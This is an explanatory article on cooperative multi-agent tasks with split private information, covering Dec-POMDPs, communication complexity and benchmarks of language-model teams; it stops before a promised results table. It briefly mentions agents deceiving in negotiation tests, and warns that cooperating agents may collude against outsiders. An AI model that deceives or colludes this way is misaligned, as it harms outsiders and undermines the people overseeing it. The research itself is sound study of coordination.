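# Cooperative tasks with distributed private information: why forced communication is used to study coordination among AI agents

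## What is a cooperative task with distributed private information?

In a cooperative task with distributed private information, team members share one goal but hold different parts of the information needed to reach it. No member can reliably reach the goal alone, so they have to communicate. Psychologists have given such tasks to groups of people since the 1940s. AI researchers now give them to software agents (programs that observe, choose and act) to study how well the agents coordinate.

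In an early example of such a task, Leavitt (1949, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*) seated five people round a table with partitions between them and gave each a card with five of six possible symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so exactly one symbol appeared on all five, and the group had to find it by passing written notes through slots. Without any notes, a member could rule out only the symbol missing from their own card, which left five candidates. Leavitt worked out that a group of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages, or eight for five people, because it takes n − 1 to collect the information in one place and another n − 1 to send out the answer.

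In Leavitt's problem, all members share the same payoff, each has private information, and none can reach the goal alone. These three features define a cooperative task with distributed private information.

A common payoff is a single score that the whole team shares. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) counts any agents with a common payoff as a team, since they want the same thing and have no private goals. Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free and each agent can send everything it observes, a team whose members report exactly what they see can do at least as well as one whose members keep quiet or lie. This is because an agent that receives the true observations can work out what a less candid teammate would have sent, and act just as it would have acted on that message. Poker and haggling over a price lack a common payoff, so they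 are not cooperative tasks in this sense.

Private information is information that one member of a team can observe and another cannot. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studies pairs of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft, counts information as private only if the partner also "needs its consequences to choose compatible work". In the paper's example, one agent sees an order for a crafting table, and the other sees which of the two must build it. The first agent should deliver a finished table if it is the builder, and hand over planks if the second agent is.

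For the third ingredient, Zhu and colleagues give an upper limit on how often an uninformed agent can succeed. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, look identical to the agent, and have no acceptable course of action in common. An agent that picks a course suited to the first task with probability p can pick one suited to the second with probability at most 1 − p, so its average success rate is at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Many tasks for teams of programs have no such limit. *Individual decision making in task-oriented groups* (Reia, Gomes and Fontanari, 2018) simulates Leavitt's card problem and contrasts it with the problems that researchers usually pose to cooperating programs, which one agent, or several working independently, could also solve.

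### The two-bit game

The smallest task with all three features uses two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees only x₁, and Agent 2 sees only x₂. Agent 2 must then say whether the bits are the same or different, and the team scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Without a message, agent 2 knows only x₂. Whichever value it sees, x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so "same" and "different" are each right with probability ½. No rule for choosing between them, including a random one, can improve on that. If agent 1 can send one bit, it sends x₁, agent 2 compares it with x₂, and the team is always right.

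In this game, neither bit alone gives any information about the answer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an everyday example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each tells the other how likely it thinks a match is, both correctly report 50 per cent whatever they have seen, so their messages convey nothing about the answer. If they exchange the connector types instead, they can work out whether the two match. Chu and Shen also tested a version that checked capacity and temperature as well as connector type. When language models reported probabilities and a standard formula combined them, the team was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a model received the specifications themselves, it was right in all 60.

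### The standard model: the Dec-POMDP

Researchers usually describe these tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state, which the agents may not fully see. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. Together, the actions determine the next state and a reward for the whole team, possibly with some randomness. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on earlier ones. The model comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), a paper that dates from 2000.

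A current version, in the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, is a tuple, or ordered list, of nine parts:

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Oⁱ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ)

| Part | Meaning | In the two-bit game |
|---|---|---|
| N | the number of agents | 2 |
| S | the possible states of the world | the two bits, plus a message slot that is blank or holds a 0 or a 1; also an end state |
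| Aⁱ | the actions open to agent i | agent 1 writes 0 or 1; agent 2 answers "same" or "different" |
| P | the transition function: how likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions | agent 1's choice goes into the blank slot; after agent 2's answer the game ends |
| Oⁱ | the observations that agent i might receive | for agent 1, a bit; for agent 2, a bit and the contents of the slot |
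| Ω | the observation function: what each agent observes in each state | agent 1 sees x₁; agent 2 sees x₂ and the slot |
| μ₀ | the probabilities of the starting states | ¼ for each pair of bits, with the slot blank |
| R | the shared reward | 1 if agent 2 answers correctly at the second step, otherwise 0 |
| γ | the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count | of no importance here, since the only reward comes at the second step |

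The game lasts two steps. Only agent 1's action has an effect at the first step, and only agent 2's at the second. A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action based on its own history of observations and actions, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The goal is to find the joint policy π with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ is the state and aₜ the agents' actions at step t. One such policy is for agent 1 to copy its bit into the slot and for agent 2 to say "same" if the slot matches its own bit.

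The tuple has no separate entry for messages. A message here is an action whose only effect is on what another agent observes. Removing the message slot from agent 2's observations, and changing nothing else, gives the silent version of the game and halves the best achievable score.

A planner who knows the whole tuple can work out the joint policy in advance, but the agents must carry it out separately, each using only its own observations. For a single agent with partial observations and a fixed number of steps, planning is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though probably not in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.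 Pynadath and Tambe showed that the team's problem becomes PSPACE-complete again if communication is free, because a team that pools every observation at every step is in effect a single agent. The extra difficulty therefore comes from the split of information rather than the number of agents.

### Free, costly and improvised channels

A communication channel is free if sending messages never reduces the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe divide that reward into a part for acting and a part for communicating, which is never positive. In a free channel, the communication part is always zero. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they have no direct effect on the payoff. If a free channel can also carry whole observations, the agents can tell each other everything they observe, and they only have to decide how to use that information.

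A limited channel carries less than the agents know, so they have to choose what to send. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which each of two agents sees a handwritten digit in red or green and may send the other a single bit. The reward depends both on the colour and on whether the digit is odd or even. One bit can convey only one of these, and the pair does best to use it for odd or even, which is worth more. The order in which agents speak also matters. In a task of Chu and Shen's, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry the team needs. With 64 entries, a table holder who speaks first must send on the order of 64 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent asks first, six bits for the question and one for the reply are enough.

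On a costly channel, each message lowers the team's score. Suppose a message in the two-bit game lowers it by c. If agent 1 always sends its bit, the team nets 1 − c, against ½ for saying nothing, so sending is better as long as c is below ½. The agents do better still if agent 1 sends a message only when it sees a 1 and agent 2 takes silence to mean 0. The team is still right every time, loses c only half the time, and nets 1 − c/2 on average, which beats saying nothing for any c below 1. So silence can be a signal if both agents treat it as one. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) makes the same observation about Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

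Agents with no message channel can still inform one another through actions that others can see. If agent 1 cannot send its message but walks through one of two equally good doors while agent 2 watches, its choice of door conveys the same bit. Pynadath and Tambe still classify such a team as having no communication, because their analysis separates messages from other actions. In this literature, "without communication" therefore does not necessarily mean that no information passes between agents.

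Signals of this sort also complicate the mathematics. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) distinguishes static teams from what are now usually called dynamic teams, in which one member's observation depends on what another has done. In a static team with normally distributed uncertainty, linear observations and a concave quadratic payoff, some linear decision rule is optimal. Even under these conditions, the best rule may be nonlinear once actions can affect observations.

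### Grounded information, conventions and theory of mind

Grounded information is what a message establishes through the rules of the task alone, without any agreement between the players. For example, a phone sends a read receipt only when the recipient opens the message, so the sender learns that it was opened even if the two have never discussed receipts. The bit in the two-bit game is not grounded, because the rules allow agent 1 to send a 1 when it has seen a 0.

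The agents need a convention to use that bit, meaning a shared rule, not fixed by the task, for choosing and interpreting actions or messages. When a phone call drops, the two speakers can't reconnect if both ring back at once or both wait. The rule "whoever rang first rings again" solves the problem, and so would the opposite rule. The two-bit game also has two workable conventions, because agent 1 can send either the bit it sees or the reverse, provided agent 2 reads the message accordingly. If the sender follows one convention and the receiver follows the other, the team is wrong every time, which is worse than not communicating. Wolski and colleagues note that ordinary training methods tend to produce arbitrary conventions, which work well with an agent's training partners and badly with anyone else.

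A convention may also never get started. If agent 1 always sends a 0 and agent 2 ignores it, neither can raise the score by changing its own behaviour, although the team scores ½ and could score 1. Varaiya calls rules that no member can improve alone "person-by-person satisfactory". Agents that learn by trial and error run into the same difficulty. Foerster and colleagues analyse a version of the two-bit game with rewards of +1 and −1 and point out that, until the agents have a code, every message earns the sender zero on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one to another.

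Theory of mind is reasoning about what another agent knows, believes or intends. Bard and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who comes up behind stopped cars on a busy street. The driver cannot see anyone crossing, but asks why the others have stopped and concludes that there is probably a pedestrian in front of them. Nobody has sent a message or agreed on a code. (A driver who had merely learned to stop behind stopped cars would do the same thing, so behaviour in one such case is weak evidence of the reasoning.)

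Theory of mind also matters for choosing how to address a partner. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divided bomb-defusal puzzles among three language-model agents, one that could not hear, one that could not speak and one that could not see. Across seven models, the teams succeeded 49 per cent of the time, with a range of 20 to 86 per cent. Li and colleagues attributed about 60 per cent of 771 losses to communication, and found that agents tried to use channels closed to their teammates despite explicit instructions about the roles.

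### Where the research comes from

These tasks appear in four lines of research. In economics, Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step towards treating other forms scientifically. Team theory asks what information each member should have and what each should do with it. Psychologists ran experiments with live groups, at first mainly to learn how the pattern of open communication channels affects performance. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes its laboratory set-up as a prototype of situations in government and business where people assemble scattered information, decide, and issue orders. Later experiments used hidden profile decisions, in which the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong option. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning,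 in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards, adopted the Dec-POMDP. Foerster and colleagues chose such settings because they believed agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the world.

Teams of language models are the newest agents studied on these tasks, and unlike the learning agents, they already share a language. *Beyond tokens* (2026) contrasts them with the agents in research on emergent language, which are fairly small and typically learn their messages and behaviour together from scratch. Language models have less need to invent a code, but they still have to find out who knows what. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), for instance, ten agents start with different shares of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks in hand and can submit a task only when it holds every piece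 that the task requires. On its turn, an agent may request pieces, send pieces and submit finished work, so progress depends on whether the agents ask for what they lack and send what others need.

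## Why require communication instead of leaving it optional?

If a group of five agents solves maths problems that any one of them could have solved alone, the group's score does not show that they worked together. One strong member may have found the answers while the others agreed. Five attempts are also more likely than one to include a right answer, whether or not the agents talk.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) gives an example of talk with little effect on decisions. Committees of two or three language models discussed 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile at each turn. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies, but in 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Yet in every set-up, members ended with their original choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The questions had no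 right answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any model should have changed its choice.

A designer can rule out these explanations by splitting the information among the members. If no member has enough facts to find the answer, a strong member cannot solve the task alone, and extra attempts by equally uninformed members help little. The score then depends on what the members tell one another and what they conclude from it.

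Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves why the split matters. Let Y be the right answer, S the information that every agent has, X₁ to X_K the private information of the K agents, and H the record of all their messages. The mutual information I(Y; H | S) measures how much the messages reveal about the answer to someone who already knows S. Agents can only put into their messages what they know, plus random noise, so

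I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S).

If everyone has the same information, the right-hand side is zero, and the messages add no information about the answer. In the two-bit game, the right-hand side is one bit, because the agents' private bits together determine the answer and the shared information is independent of it.

This result concerns information, not computation. A language model rarely draws every useful conclusion from the facts it has, so a discussion may help simply by making it work through those facts again. Working alone for longer might help just as much. Splitting the information between agents also doesn't guarantee that communication will be useful, since they still have to disclose their facts, understand one another and combine what they learn.

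A common payoff also removes selfishness as a possible explanation for failure. In a negotiation, a buyer who hides the highest price they would pay may be bargaining well. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, point out that negotiation tests often reward agents for withholding information and deceiving. When agents share a score and can send messages freely, they gain nothing by hiding a needed fact, so failure suggests poor coordination. This inference holds only if the agents could have solved the problem with all the facts, which designers check with a full-information baseline. Language models, however, usually learn about the common payoff from their instructions, and nothing guarantees that they will pursue it.

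### Debate among equally informed agents

Multi-agent debate leaves communication optional. Several agents answer the same question independently, then read each other's answers and may revise their own. After one or more rounds, the team usually takes a majority vote. Researchers can measure what the discussion contributes by comparing this vote with one among agents that never communicated.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting, using teams of five agents on seven benchmarks. Debate often beat a single agent, but on average a vote taken before any discussion did better than debate. In their model of why, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose it. If all five agents start with a weight of 6 on the right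 answer and a combined weight of 4 on the wrong ones, three of them will answer correctly on average. The weights then become 9 and 6, so the chance of a right answer is still 60 per cent. A particular debate may raise or lower that chance, but the average doesn't change, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites their proof alongside the martingale result.

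Experiments also disagree, though most favour the vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent answers from the same model. The two methods were about equally accurate, but debate processed 3.4 times as much text because the agents reread one another's answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found a small advantage for debate with a similar amount of computation. The lead was 1.3 percentage points, or 13 of the 1,000 questions tested.

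| Study | Models | One agent | Vote without talk | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

(For Choi and colleagues, the debate column gives the version with the best average. The studies used different questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

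Debate can also make answers much less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one small model solved 20.7 per cent of a set of hard arithmetic problems after debating, compared with 48.3 per cent when each copy revised its own work alone.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debate. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the teams averaged 4.2 percentage points lower and did no better in 74 per cent of cases. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may be more negative than that of the literature as a whole.

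A single agent can also compete with a team, without any voting, if it is allowed as much reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent the same total reasoning budget as several kinds of team, including a debating pair, on questions that require chaining several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With some models, the single agent improved further when the prompt told it to identify ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering.

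Debate tends to beat one quick answer but does not reliably beat the same effort spent without talking. Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than today's best. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a leading model may already answer nearly every question on an old benchmark, leaving debate little to improve. This is a growing problem for tests with optional communication. Splitting information among agents avoids this problem, because a model that would succeed with all the facts can still fail when its teammates hold some of them.

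Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran both kinds of test on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. On ordinary exam questions, debate scored 56.7 per cent and voting 58.1 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the second test, five agents each saw the same four facts favouring a wrong option, plus two of the six facts favouring the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time, but the debating team was right only 18.2 per cent of the time. A lack of attempts does not explain the low score, since a vote over 30 independent answers from agents with partial information was right just 1 per cent of the time.

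The debating team still did worse than random guessing among the four options, which would score 25 per cent. It also did no better than teams whose messages the experimenter had replaced with text about other problems, so its advantage over silent voting is not evidence that the agents exchanged useful facts. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6 per cent of cases, which may explain why they failed.

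Some of debate's clearest successes also involve unequal information. Qian describes work by Kenton and colleagues in which two models argued before a judge. Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge must give up an existing belief.

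### Communication and understanding as abilities in their own right

Researchers argued for studying such abilities separately before language-model teams existed. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that AI researchers have concentrated on the intelligence of individual agents and on games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. They estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent work cited in machine learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

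Skill at two-player games of pure conflict is weak evidence of skill at coordination. Bard and colleagues explain that such a game may have several equilibria, or sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Each player can safely follow any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. In a cooperative game, such as the two-bit game, players can ruin the result by following different equilibria.

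Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments, and having institutions such as norms and rules. They illustrate understanding with two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, while the other would be happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know the first one's preference, the second may choose D and end up working alone. They would then fail to cooperate because one lacked a fact about the other, even though both are capable and want compatible things.

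"Understanding" here means taking adequate account of how others will behave. An agent can do this by reasoning about their beliefs (theory of mind) or merely by having adapted to them through training.

Communication needs separate study because it depends on common ground, the conventions and other background knowledge that let each agent interpret what the other says. Dafoe and colleagues call for tasks in which cooperative abilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". Splitting the information between agents is one way to make communication crucial to success.

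They were more optimistic about private information, writing that the problem "is easily overcome" with enough common interest and a means of communication. Teams of language models have since often failed despite having both, as Llama did in the split-facts test.

These failures matter in practice for deployed agents. Davidson and colleagues expect more and more systems to combine agents from different developers, with different information, tools and permissions. Developers can write fixed rules for how such agents exchange messages, but they cannot foresee every situation or force other organisations to adopt the rules, so the agents will sometimes have to work out how to communicate as they go. Davidson and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who traced failures in popular multi-agent systems partly to ineffective communication and conflicting behaviour, even though those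 systems had carefully planned roles.

### Objections to the design

A test that forbids teams from putting all their files in one place may seem pointless, since real teams can often do so. Tran and Kiela's theory supports this objection, with reasoning similar to Pynadath and Tambe's about candid teammates. A single agent with all the team's information can in principle do at least as well as the team, because it could write the members' messages itself and then make the same decision.

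However, privacy rules and organisational boundaries often prevent agents from pooling information, as Davidson and colleagues note. The theory also assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of the information it has, whereas language models can overlook or confuse facts in long inputs. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive with a single agent when this happens. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that decides which agent speaks next and whether it should challenge, clarify or supply evidence. Teams using this controller sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent saw all the information.

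The file-sharing objection therefore limits what we can learn from these tasks about when to build a team, but it does not weaken them as tests of communication. Similarly, a driving examiner may ask for a parallel park on a street full of easier spaces to see whether the driver can do it.

A stronger objection is that artificial splits of information may not resemble real ones. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, defend theirs by pointing to medical specialists who each know part of a case, and to engineers who investigate a failure from separate logs. They also tested people on three of their tasks. Human groups were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start, so the difficulty is not peculiar to language models.

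But they selected most of the tasks in their full benchmark from 200 computer-generated candidates, keeping the 57 in which agents usually succeeded when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own. Selecting tasks this way finds good tests of communication, but it cannot show how often similar situations arise at work. The agents also did not know that their information differed, while a cardiologist and a radiologist would normally expect theirs to differ.

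Communication can matter much less when information is split in a less contrived way. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three agents forecast the answers to 250 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, using up to 20 documents per question. All the agents read half of the documents, and each remaining document went to only one agent. When the agents debated, their error, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.165. When they kept their private documents but did not talk, it was 0.170, a difference that was not statistically significant. When every agent read everything and they debated in the usual way, it was 0.182. Most of the benefit of splitting the documents therefore seems to have come from averaging independent readings. The benefit also depended on the style of debate. When every agent read everything but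 they exchanged only arguments and sources, without numerical forecasts, the error was again 0.165, although the split still helped on a second set of questions.

This objection limits the conclusions. A failure rate on carefully constructed splits shows that a weakness exists, but not how often deployed teams will fail.

Tasks with shared goals also leave out deception and bargaining. Dafoe and colleagues regard pure common interest as one end of a range, with most situations mixing shared and conflicting interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. They already know everything relevant, so clearer messages would not help; they need a way to make binding promises. A task with a common payoff cannot test whether agents can make such promises or spot a lie.

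Leaving out conflicting interests limits what we can conclude from success much more than what we can conclude from failure. Communication is easiest when interests coincide, so agents that can't pass on a needed fact then are unlikely to do better when interests conflict. Agents that succeed may still be easy to deceive. They may also use their skill against outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the abilities that help a group cooperate can also help it collude.

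## How can a designer show that a task requires communication, and how much?

A designer can measure what communication is worth in a task by comparing three scores. F is the full-information score, which a single agent achieves when it has everything the team knows. S is the silent score, which the team achieves when its members can pass no information to one another. C is the score of the communicating team. The share of the gap between silence and full information that the team recovers is

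(C − S) / (F − S).

The share is 0 for a team whose messages add nothing and 1 for a team that matches the fully informed agent. In the two-bit game, where S is 50 per cent and F is 100 per cent, a team that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time recovers 80 per cent of the gap.

Many tasks force communication only partly. Suppose the team must say whether at least one of the two bits is 1. If agent 2 sees a 1, it knows the answer is yes. If it sees a 0, the answer depends on agent 1's bit, and agent 2 can only guess. Without any message, it is therefore right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 75 per cent. A team that scores 90 per cent on this task has closed only 60 per cent of the gap between 75 per cent and a perfect score.

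How much communication a task requires depends on the question the team must answer as much as on how the information is split. Suppose ten agents each hold one random bit. If the team must say whether at least one bit is 1, an agent that always answers yes, without communicating, is right in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. If the team must say whether the number of 1s is odd, an agent that lacks even one of the ten bits can do no better than chance.

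A narrow gap also makes the recovered share unreliable. If F is 80 per cent and S is 75 per cent, an error of one point in C changes the share by 20 points. Designers therefore prefer tasks with a wide gap. The HiddenBench benchmark, for example, includes only tasks that meet set thresholds for both baselines.

### Measuring the two baselines

The fully informed agent should receive its information in the same form as the team. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they looked for a minimal set of facts, using a model to check that the facts together supported the right decision and that removing any one left it unsupported. They also checked that no team member could reach the right decision alone, and that GPT-5.5 could solve the task at least once when it had all the facts.

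Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in source documents. An experimenter who compared a single agent given the facts with a team given the documents would wrongly attribute the whole 42.8-point drop to communication.

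The 22.9 points are F − C, the loss that remains despite communication. To calculate what share of the gap communication recovered, we also need S, the silent team's score. If a silent team would have scored 40 points below the single model, the communicating team recovered 43 per cent of the gap. If the silent team would have scored 80 points below, it recovered 71 per cent.

S should be the best score that any silent team could achieve. A designer can calculate it in a small game, but in a larger one experiments give only a lower bound, because an untried silent strategy may score higher. Muting a team that has learned to rely on messages is a particularly weak way to estimate S, since it mainly measures how badly that team copes without them.

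*AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long joint tasks for language models, has two silent baselines. In one, the agents lose their chat and message tools. In the other, they also start with a shared plan written by people, which helps to test whether agreement in advance could replace messages during the task. A third baseline gives every role and item to one agent. That agent solved 28.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 5.7 per cent for random actions. The paper treats this low score as confirmation that the tasks need several agents. But one agent may fail because it has too much to do in the time allowed, so the score does not show that several agents would need to communicate.

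### How many bits must the agents exchange?

These scores measure how much messages improve performance, but not how long the messages must be. In both two-bit tasks, agent 1 needs to send only one bit, although that bit improves performance by 50 percentage points in one task and 25 in the other.

The theory of communication complexity, which Yao introduced in 1979, deals with how much communication a problem requires. Two parties each hold an input and want to compute something that depends on both. They agree on a protocol in advance and can calculate for as long as they like. The problem's communication complexity is the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case using the best protocol.

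*Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* (2021) calls equality arguably the simplest problem in the field. Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and must decide whether the strings are identical. With n = 1, this is the two-bit game. Alice can send her whole string, which takes n bits, and no protocol that is always right can use fewer.

To see why, suppose that Alice and Bob exchange the same messages when both hold string u as when both hold a different string v. If Alice holds u and Bob holds v, each responds as if the other held the same string, so they exchange those messages again and Bob wrongly concludes that the strings are equal. Each of the 2ⁿ possible strings therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and distinguishing 2ⁿ sequences takes n bits. If Alice must learn the answer too, Bob sends one more bit, for the total of n +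 1 given in *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008).

Alice and Bob need far fewer bits if they can tolerate a small risk of error and see the same random coin flips. They use the flips to select positions in the string, including each with probability ½. Alice tells Bob whether she has an odd or even number of 1s at those positions, and Bob compares this with his own count. Their answers always match if the strings are equal, but differ half the time if the strings are not. Repeating this 20 times with new coin flips takes 20 bits and misses a difference less than one time in a million, however long the strings are. If each party can flip coins only in private, they need at most on the order of log n extra bits for n-bit strings, according to a theorem by Newman described in the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019).

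A designer who wants to force long messages should be careful with equality, because agents that share a random seed could solve it with short ones. Looking up one entry in a partner's table is a safer choice if the table holder must speak first. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) proves that the message must then grow in proportion to the size of the table, even if the agents share a random seed and some errors are allowed.

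A task with high communication complexity can still have a high silent score. Two random ten-bit strings are equal in only one of 1,024 cases, so a silent team that always answers "different" is almost always right. To bring the silent score down to 50 per cent, the designer has to make half of the pairs equal.

The theory also assumes that the parties use every bit perfectly, which language models don't. Some benchmarks, such as Silo-Bench, grade their tasks by complexity level, but models may need to communicate much more than the minimum. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, messages were limited to 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the question spoke first. When the agent with the table instead sent labelled entries without knowing the question, they answered 74 correctly. For tables of up to 64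 entries, a more compact code removed the disadvantage of sending entries without knowing the question.

An agent may still fail a task after receiving a complete message. With 1,024 entries, the coded table fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so the problem was in using the message, not sending it. A third model, Gemma, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first gave it no advantage.

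A designer can also find out how much communication a team needs by varying the length limit on its messages. When Park and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message on 53 legal tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

### How hard is it to plan for such a team?

Communication complexity assumes that Alice and Bob already have a good protocol, but finding one may be the harder problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning in Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

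Trying every plan is infeasible even in small cases. If an agent can receive either of two observations at each step, it may have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after ten steps. With two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each history, a number with 309 digits. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, point out that proving such doubly exponential growth unavoidable would first require proving that NEXP contains problems that no exponential-time method can solve.

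The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may be neighbours and the top left corner needs a particular tile. Each agent sees one position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's position. The team loses a point if the agents have the same position but name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring positions and name tiles that may not be neighbours. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only have to find two suitable tiles.

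Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, added messages with a price to this model. In their version, each exchange reveals the full state of the world to both agents. If exchanges are free, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. (Pynadath and Tambe's harder case, PSPACE, allows part of the state to stay hidden even after the agents pool their observations.)

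Communication can raise the team's score, but if each message carries a penalty, finding the best plan is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages. This is because the penalty may be so large that the agents should never send a message, which leaves the planner with the original problem to solve.

Goldman and Zilberstein also proved that if agents' pooled observations determine the state and every message carries the same penalty, the agents can do as well as possible by sending what they observe, without a special language. If the penalties differ, a partial report may be better, such as one coordinate of a robot's position instead of two.

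These results all concern the worst case. The two-bit game is also a Dec-POMDP, and it is easy to solve. So a designer cannot cite NEXP-completeness as evidence that a particular task is difficult or requires messages.

### The Einstein puzzle: success without talking

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed a task that seems to require communication. It is based on Einstein puzzles, in which players work out an arrangement from a list of clues. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner and must put every object into its correct bin. Each player can reach only the two bins on their own side, an area in front of them and a common area in the middle.

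All but one of the clues place two objects in the same bin, row, column or diagonal, and the remaining clue gives the exact bin of one object. Together they allow only one arrangement, and removing any clue about a pair of objects would allow others. Peng and colleagues divided the clues between the players so that neither had enough to work out the whole arrangement. On each turn, a player could move an object, pass or, if the setting allowed it, share a clue or ask about an object. In the four settings, players could both ask and share, only share, only share in reply to a question, or not communicate at all.

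They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on games generated by a planning program, training separately for each setting. Each model then played 300 new games involving four, five or six objects with a copy of itself. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before each move. Some also had a verifier, a program that checked up to four proposed actions against the rules, the earlier messages and the clues known to the player, and chose the first valid one. The table gives the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B.

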